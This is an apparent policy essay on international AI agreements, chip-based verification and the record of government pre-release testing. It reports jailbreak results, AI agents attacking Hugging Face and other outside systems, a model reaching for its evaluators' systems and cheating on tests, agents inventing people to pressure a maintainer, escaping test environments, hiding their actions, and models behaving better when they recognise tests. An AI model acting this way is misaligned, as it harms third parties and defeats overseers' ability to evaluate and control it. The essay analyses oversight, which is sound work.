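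In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, people who work for the leading developers wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Their main worry was that AI would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities would then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked Washington to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let governments "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, but they wanted governments to have the means to slow development, which they said the world lacks.

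One version of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) quoted a count of 1,324 a few days after its publication. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape the wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing development was "in everyone's interest".

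The letter is good evidence that competition discourages caution, since the signatories make these decisions or work beside the people who do. It is weaker evidence that a treaty would fix the problem. Companies that are already ahead have something to gain if everybody slows down together, and nearly all of the best-known signatories work for American companies. Their employers would be worse off if Chinese developers didn't join the slowdown, which is presumably why the signatories asked for an international effort and not an American rule.

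### Countries without a developer

Most countries never face the choice in the example. They bear some of the harm from frontier models, but they have no developer to test and no power to order tests in other countries. Britain has dealt with this by building an institute good enough that foreign companies want its help, and the EU by making compliance a condition of access to its very large market, but neither option is open to Kenya or Peru.

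An agreement could give such countries test results before a model reaches their citizens and a say in what the tests cover. They now get little of either. The World Internet Conference found particularly clear gaps in how its 24 countries exchange information about cross-border risks and practise responding to them together. It calls for joint incident reporting and coordinated evaluations whose results other countries can compare and review. Countries can get some of this through direct deals with developers, as several governments did with OpenAI in 2026. But a company can end such a deal, and so can its home government, as happened in June when Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days.

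### Foreign and open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models are the hardest case for purely national oversight. CAISI has tested several of them, usually after anyone could download them. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Finding this before release might have led to better safeguards, but once the model was public, CAISI could only warn people.

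The same thing happened a year later with GLM-5.3, a more capable model. CAISI's test still helped American companies decide whether to use the model and showed defenders what attackers now had, but it didn't reduce the number of attackers who had it. As in the worked example, only China could have required a test before release, and Americans would have received much of the benefit.

A recent release from another Chinese developer, Moonshot, suggests that companies may show some restraint without a treaty. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. No international rule required Moonshot to give up some capability that paying customers might have wanted.

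Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the model's improvement, however. The previous model scored 33%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro gained 48 percentage points when it would otherwise have gained 57.5. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the missing material back in. By 3 December the model led open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The episode shows that a Chinese developer will accept somewhat lower performance to reduce misuse, which is encouraging for anyone trying to negotiate an agreement. It also shows how much risk remains when each developer decides for itself how much restraint is enough.

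An agreement on open-weight models would probably have to specify which ones nobody may publish, which is contentious even within the United States. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials as "flirting with restrictions on open source", which many people regard as illiberal. Anthropic, which often warns about Chinese models, has said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison noted. A narrower rule would require developers to test models before publishing their weights and to withhold the few that exceed an agreed threshold for, say, help with biological weapons. Developers could still publish most open-weight models. The case for such a rule is that publication is irreversible, so a country that allows it in effect decides for all the others.

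### An inspection agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could build on one another, one national and three international. The first is national regulation based on computing power. A company would notify its government before a very large training run and might later need permission for it. The company would also protect the model from theft, report on its data centres and let independent testers examine the model before release.

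Belfield's International AI Agency would copy much of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards for nuclear safeguards, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections partly because they also get this help, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the agency. An AI agency could similarly offer computing power and training to countries that have no frontier developer.

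The agency would build on work that national institutes already do. The institutes would run tests, compare results and agree on the best testing method for each danger, which would become the international standard. The agency could then check whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and whether outside testers' findings were consistent with those policies. Remote monitoring of data centres would come later, followed by visits from inspectors.

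In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an alternative in which an international body would inspect regulators instead of companies. It is modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well each country supervises its airlines. The international body would examine CAISI or the EU's AI Office and certify that its tests met the common standard. This is easier for governments to accept because no foreign inspector would need to enter Anthropic's or Z.ai's offices. But an auditor who sees only a national regulator's paperwork may not notice if the regulator is under pressure to go easy on its country's best company. Belfield regards the two designs as points on a spectrum, and an agency could start with regulators and inspect a few companies to check the regulators' work.

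Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but don't agree about AI. They also point out that uranium is a physical material and software isn't. Belfield answers that tests will produce evidence about the danger, and that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity even though the result is a file. The answer about equipment works only for training, because someone can copy a finished model onto a disk and carry it across a border.

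Other proposals would give the international body more power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national institutes could audit models above a computing threshold and pause their development if the risk was unacceptable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research while leaving people free to use current AI applications.

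### A chip treaty and an allied project

An international AI agency would need a way to make countries comply. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would provide one, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that broke the rules would lose access to new chips until it complied.

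The threat is credible because very few companies can make these chips or the machines that produce them, and those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country can't easily stockpile chips, since each generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. The treaty would not affect ordinary electronics. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips were state-of-the-art AI chips.

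The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but it does so to hold back a rival. Under Belfield's proposal, China could get the chips by meeting stated conditions, which would give it a reason to comply that the present controls don't. He admits that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement, as some countries resent the NPT for allowing a dangerous technology to some countries and forbidding it to others. Restrictions also encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need fewer chips.

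That last problem looks more serious than it did in 2024. Belfield assumed that frontier models would keep needing far more computing power, and wrote that better algorithms would weaken his case. By Anthropic's own account, a Chinese laboratory produced GLM-5.3, which has hacking abilities similar to Mythos Preview's, about five months after that model, despite years of export controls. Access to chips probably still determines who reaches the frontier first, but the lead seems to last only months. A treaty that relied on chips alone would have to achieve something useful in that time.

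Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining private projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Training the largest models in a few heavily guarded facilities would make theft harder, and the governments involved would not have to ask for early access. However, those governments would, awkwardly, be inspecting models they were also developing. China might reasonably see an allied project as an attempt to race against it. Companies also need the project's money less than Belfield expected, since they have so far financed frontier training themselves.

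### How inspectors would check compliance

Cold War treaties show that rivals can inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched every truck leaving a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah (AMC Insights, 2026). The IAEA now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does its work with only about 100 inspectors.

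The Biological Weapons Convention shows why an AI agreement could be hard to verify. It has no standing inspection system, partly because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, according to War on the Rocks, a defence analysis site. Disputes over trade secrets and export controls also contributed to the failure of negotiations to create one. War on the Rocks places AI computing between the cases that are easy to verify and those that are hard. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large physical object, but an inspector who looks at the building can't tell whether the chips are training a model to design weapons or to translate text.

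Inspectors would therefore have to find out where the chips are and what they are being used for. Belfield suggests a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number and records every sale. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of sites to look for missing chips. They could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals have a known maximum speed, so a reply from a chip much further away than its owner claims will arrive too late.

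Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a developer won't hand its model to a foreign inspector. *If you can't trust then verify*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes one solution:

1. The data centre's operator records a hash of each output. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data.
2. Thousands of times a day, the inspector picks an output to audit.
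3. The operator copies the input, the model's weights and the other necessary files to a secure room inside the data centre.
4. Computers belonging to both sides receive the files there and confirm that the calculation was what the operator said it was.

The inspector learns whether the operator told the truth without any secrets leaving the building. Random audits can detect even rare falsification. If a fraction *f* of the recorded outputs is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1,000 audits a day, an operator who falsifies 1% of the outputs has about one chance in 23,000 of going undetected for a day. An operator who falsifies 0.1% has a 37% chance of going undetected for a day, but less than a 0.1% chance of going undetected for a week.

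Verification works only in data centres that the inspectors know about. A facility for the largest training runs would be hard to hide, because satellites can see power plants and cooling equipment. Belfield cites a forecast that a frontier run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses. Verification is least reliable for modified copies of existing models. A laboratory that trained an open-weight model further on hacking, for example, would need far less electricity and could do it in an ordinary building.

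Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the more modest claim that trusted and confidential ways of checking claims about AI could reduce the risk of an arms race. The methods for checking chips and calculations look feasible on paper, but nobody has yet used them to police an agreement between rival governments. A pilot in a few willing countries would therefore be more informative than another design.

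### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent plan for an agreement in late 2026 is British. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had promised in September to broker a global deal when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, presenting the country as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan a name and some content. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

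- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from UK AISI, which he quoted to a parliamentary committee. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026),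 Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which resembles what Amodei wants from American law.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact. Its members, which include the United States, China, France and Britain, are home to nearly every frontier developer, and the group is small enough to negotiate. UK AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help those without their own testers even if the compact failed.

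So far, though, the compact is a set of principles that no one has signed. The announcement mentions no penalties and doesn't say whether the commitments would be binding or who would choose the experts. The G20 works by consensus, so a single member can weaken or block a text. Of the four guardrails, independent checking would make the most difference, but it is likely to be the hardest to keep in the text. A compact with only the other three would add little to the Bletchley Declaration.

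### The United Nations and the US-China talks

The UN offers the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and the scientific panel whose appointment the United States later opposed. Neither body covers military AI, and the panel can only advise. Critics of an AI agency object that governments don't share a view of the danger, and the two bodies could still help with that. The UN system has more to build on for chemical weapons. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* points out that the OPCW has 193 member states and legal powers of inspection, and that it reported in March 2026 on how AI is changing chemical research. AI companies have hired people to do similar verification work, but those people answer only to the companies.

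The United States and China do most frontier AI development, so talks between these two governments alone could cover most of it. At the White House in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed on a channel for AI safety. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

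Exchanging testing methods is a modest aim, but it addresses the GLM-5.3 problem more directly than any other proposal. If Chinese evaluators knew how CAISI tests for hacking ability, they could run similar tests before a Chinese company published its weights. It is unclear whether they would act on the results. A week after Bessent's speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

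Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). During the visit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Analysts who spoke to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations.

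Bureaucracy may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither country has a mature system for governing frontier AI, and that agencies with overlapping powers will make the dialogue hard to run. This is a point in favour of national testing, because a government that hasn't decided which agency examines a model can't easily promise another government that the model will be examined.

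### Slowness, cheating and refusal

Arms control can be quick when the parties want something narrow. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks of final negotiations, after years of failing to agree on a wider ban. The treaty needed no inspectors, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from a distance. The AI equivalent would be an agreement on something easy to check, such as prompt incident reports or a test before anyone publishes the weights of a very large model. A full inspection agency would take much longer. Opponents who say that a treaty would arrive too late can point to the IAEA, which took 13 years after its founding to agree on its model for inspections. Nobody should plan on having such an agency for the next generation of models.

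Even if some countries tried to cheat, supporters can argue that inspections only need to make large violations likely enough to be discovered that governments prefer to comply. The random audits would do that for declared data centres. They would not catch a small team modifying an open-weight model, but neither would national testing. Intrusion is a more serious drawback. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to protect.

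The hardest objection to answer is that the major powers would refuse to join. The American government rejects global governance of AI, and an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers. Other countries could still share tests and set conditions for selling models in their markets. In theory, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could also threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, though Taiwan seems unlikely to do so because it relies on the United States for its defence.

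Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely, because of disputes over chips and fears of espionage. Such an agency would harmonise the rules for OpenAI, Google and Mistral and reduce the pressure on each of their governments to weaken oversight. It would not cover Z.ai or Moonshot, whose open-weight models best illustrate why national oversight isn't enough. For those models, a limited bargain between the United States and China would do more than a detailed treaty among allies. Trump opposes global regulation, but he has already agreed with Xi on a dialogue and an alert channel, so such a bargain is still possible. Neither of these measures obliges China to test a model before its developer publishes the weights.

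## Whether government tests find dangers before release

If Washington and Beijing exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, they will gain little unless the methods work. Government evaluators have a good record of finding dangerous capabilities and an even better record of finding weaknesses in safeguards, but there is much less evidence that developers act on the findings. Tests timed to a release can also miss harm that a model does earlier, while its developer is still experimenting with it, as happened on a large scale in July 2026.

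### What each kind of test can show

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous. The simplest version is a set of questions that a computer marks. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, with the evaluator asking questions as a user would. Evaluators now also give an agent tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden piece of data in a cyber range, a simulated network built to resemble a real target. If the agent succeeds, the model has the capability, at least under those conditions. A failure is less informative, because somebody with more time or better tools might get the same model to succeed.

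AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how staff spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and helps it work through a task. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, though the model hadn't changed. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary one. Attackers can make the same improvements after a release, so a low score is better read as a minimum for what the model can do than as an estimate of it.

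A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get help that a model is supposed to refuse. Evaluators act as attackers and record how long they need. If they succeed, they have found a weakness in the safeguards. If they give up after 100 hours, they have shown only that the safeguards resisted those people for that long. Even a successful attack doesn't show that the answers were accurate or that a novice could have used them.

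Trials with human participants measure how much a model helps people do a task. In one of AISI's trials, people without a scientific background wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a procedure with viruses. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for those using frontier models than for those using only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because this figure compares odds, the success rate itself was less than 4.7 times as high. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the AI group's rate would be 54%. If 5% had, it would be 20%.

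Either result would be worrying, but a person with a feasible protocol can still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The most determined participants may have both used the model more and worked harder in other ways. A trial that finds no effect is reassuring only if it had enough participants to detect one and they resembled the people the government is worried about. Recruiting participants and waiting for them to finish laboratory work takes time, so such a trial would be hard to fit into a 30-day review.

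### Results from 2024 and 2025

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. AISI published their joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, when both models were already on sale. In the o1 evaluation, the American team used 40 publicly available hacking challenges. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), and the best older model solved 14 (35%). The test could show that o1 was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not how close it was to being dangerous.

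For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report, published in December 2025, was the first broad public account and covered more than 30 systems. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which require less than a year of human experience. Two years later, they completed half on average. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires over ten years of human experience.

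The biology and chemistry tests used two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with relevant doctorates scored roughly 40% to 50%. Models outscored these experts in biology in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts. Models' success rate on 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The leading models were good at the early steps, such as obtaining computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. They also did badly on cyber ranges that required several successful steps in a row.

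In its safeguard tests, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested, though the effort required rose. An expert needed 10 minutes for one leading system and over 7 hours for another released six months later. This is roughly the 40-fold improvement the government advertised, but it comes from comparing two systems on biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. Across a wider group of models, AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into it.

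The report deliberately doesn't rank developers, so readers can't tell whose system lasted ten minutes. That information would be useful to a hospital choosing a supplier, but also to an attacker choosing a target.

### Results on 2026 models

AISI has since published results for named models. The Decoder reported that in AISI's expert-level hacking tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The gap between the top two was within the margin of error, but both scored well above the others.

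Multi-step attacks that most models failed to complete in 2025 also became possible. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two cyber ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can usually try more than once, so for most purposes it is enough to know that the model can complete the attacks.

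These results also changed the estimated pace of progress. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too. AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a forecast, but tests planned around the slower figure would have been badly out of date within a few months.

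Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automatic monitor can miss some cases. In one case, staff had accidentally made the test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. Cheating can make a score too high, but an attempt like this also gives some evidence of the model's abilities.

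The American record on 2026 models is harder to assess because most of the detailed public results, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3, concern Chinese models. The public cannot tell whether CAISI has found serious dangers in unreleased American models.

### What developers changed

Companies have made changes in response to some government findings. The UK government (2025) said that AISI was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used. The most specific public examples from companies date from September 2025. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and that the company fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that it had restructured part of its safeguards because of the government testers'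 findings.

These companies acted without any legal duty, which is evidence for the voluntary system. But they changed security and safeguards, which is much easier than retraining a model or giving up a launch. No developer is widely known to have cancelled a release because a government evaluator objected.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, is the best attempt to count responses to evaluation findings. It examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change and attributing it to the finding. Governments cited or used 40 findings from a slightly larger group of 211,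 and took binding action only once.

The remaining 14% probably underestimates how often companies respond. A company that fixes a flaw quietly, or without crediting the person who found it, counts as not responding. The study also covers academic and private evaluators, who are easier for a developer to ignore than a government institute is, and it leaves out findings that governments share only in confidence. Even so, people who argue that testing makes models safer currently have only 25 documented examples to cite, and not all of them come from governments.

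Casper and his colleagues compare this with food, medicines, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have more formal ways to follow up a finding. They recommend similar mechanisms for AI. A modest version would require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, and the evaluator to retest after any fix. It wouldn't involve licensing, and the developer could still disagree with a finding in its answer.

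### Time, staff and computing power

Outside evaluators usually get limited time and access. Under Order 14409, the government has up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. If evaluators spent two weeks improving the scaffold, as AISI did, they would have about two weeks left for testing, and the company would have almost no time to fix anything they found.

In December 2025 AISI had the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's. Testing also depends on computing power. In July 2026 AISI showed that standard evaluations limit how much computation an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes the measured capability. A criminal group might use more computation than the evaluators allowed, and a foreign intelligence service certainly would.

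Small budgets make rare behaviour especially hard to detect. If a model does something dangerous in 1 run out of 1,000, an evaluator who runs a test 122 times has only about an 11% chance of seeing it. A company that runs the same model 20,000 times should expect to see it 20 times. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 122 clean runs, that is 2.5%, which would be far too high for a model that millions of people use.

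The American threshold also leaves a gap, because Order 14409 as written judges models only by their cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping to design a pathogen would not be covered. CAISI can test for biological dangers under separate agreements, but only with companies that have signed one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake in the cyber standard or in how the NSA applies it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which don't depend on developers' money, should assess the evaluations independently. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, though adding another assessor would take up some of the 30 days.

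A developer may also skip a voluntary test. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. When a test takes place, a model that recognises it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and AISI noted in its trends report that models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use.

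### The Hugging Face breach

More time, money and access could in principle fix all these limits, but not the timing of the tests. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began an internal experiment with ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation, and launched tens of thousands of agents based on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attacks lasted six days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had thought until the independent review that only one or two agents were responsible.

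The attack came from agents in an internal test, not from a criminal or customer misusing a model. The test took place before any public release, so a review scheduled for the weeks before a launch would have come too late. An earlier standard capability test might not have helped much either, because evaluators who run one agent at a time won't see what agents do together. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI and had given GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organisations in June, so CAISI may well have tested one of the models involved. It could have correctly reported that the model was very good at hacking without foreseeing that hundreds of copies would share information and attack an outside company.

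The company's arrangements mattered as much as the model's abilities. OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat has four parts: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Only alignment is a property of the model, so an evaluator would have to look at how the company runs its experiments to assess the rest.

Anthropic's four incidents, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems, were also accidents during testing. An outside partner had built the evaluations and told the models that they had no internet access, but had connected them by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched 481 million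 transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A government evaluator with a copy of the model and a few weeks had little chance of hearing about an incident that the developer itself took about seven months to notice.

In November, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety and cited the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches as reasons for it (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

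### An accident in the government's own tests

Moving dangerous experiments from companies to government wouldn't solve the problem either. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's tests of seven models on two cyber ranges in late July 2026. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was then its normal practice, and switched off the filters that usually block cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

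Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but this was partly luck, since in several cases only an alert human prevented it. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual network traffic and contained it within about an hour.

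Some of the tests were faulty, and the agent's instructions led it to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in a simulated setting and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the setting was a simulation, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as simulated.

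The episode is mixed evidence on whether government testing works. AISI found a serious danger that apparently nobody had seen so clearly before, and published it a week later. However, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, about seven weeks earlier. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to bypass the institute, so AISI presumably had a chance to examine Mythos 5 before its release and did not find the danger.

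AISI has since stopped providing open internet access as standard in its cyber tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. These changes make testing safer, but they also make the test conditions a little less like those a real attacker would have.

### Evaluators inside the company

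Amodei and Burnham have both suggested putting assessors inside the laboratories to address harm during development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already done something like this. In May 2026 it published a report on the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments and trying to hide what they had done.

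After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate on its premises. METR (2026) says the first visit was meant to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. The repeated visits improved the findings but depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the usual difficulty over what assessors may publish. A developer that can withdraw from an assessment may be more willing to start one, but it can also withhold bad findings and disclose only that a review took place. METR's agreement for its May report was better because METR could publish without the companies' approval. METR still left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

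Governments could do more of this work themselves. In July AISI reported on a programme in which its staff attack the monitoring systems that AI companies use to watch their own agents. These attacks test a company's ability to notice trouble, which is closer to what failed in the summer than a model's hacking skill is. Inspectors would still need to begin testing well before a launch and repeat it regularly.

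### Useful warnings and a record of hits and misses

Supporters of government testing can accept most of these criticisms and still think the tests worthwhile, because a test can help defenders even if it is imperfect or doesn't stop a release. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. So when AISI finds that a new closed model can carry out a complete network attack, banks and hospitals can patch their systems, even if the developer changes nothing, and they have roughly half a year to do so before anyone can download a similar model.

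This reply works well for bad results on capability tests, provided that they reach the defenders, which is a problem for the unpublished American results. It doesn't work for good results. Some critics argue that evaluation puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a developer may proceed unless somebody else shows that its model is dangerous. AISI does not present its evaluations as comprehensive safety assessments. A weak test could do more harm than no test if a minister or a company treats a clean result as permission to go ahead.

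Governments could check whether their tests predict real danger. Before each model's release, evaluators would write down what harm they expected, then compare this with what happened over the following year or two.

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators gave a warning | Hit | False alarm, or a warning that people acted on |
| Evaluators gave no warning | Miss | Correct clearance |

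If few attacks follow a warning, it is hard to tell whether the danger was exaggerated or the restrictions and patches worked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 sceptics argued Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, in part because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Open-weight models offer a partial way to tell. Once one reaches the score that caused the alarm, nobody can restrict access to it, and evaluators can check whether the attacks they predicted arrive. Patching would still complicate the comparison, but less than before.

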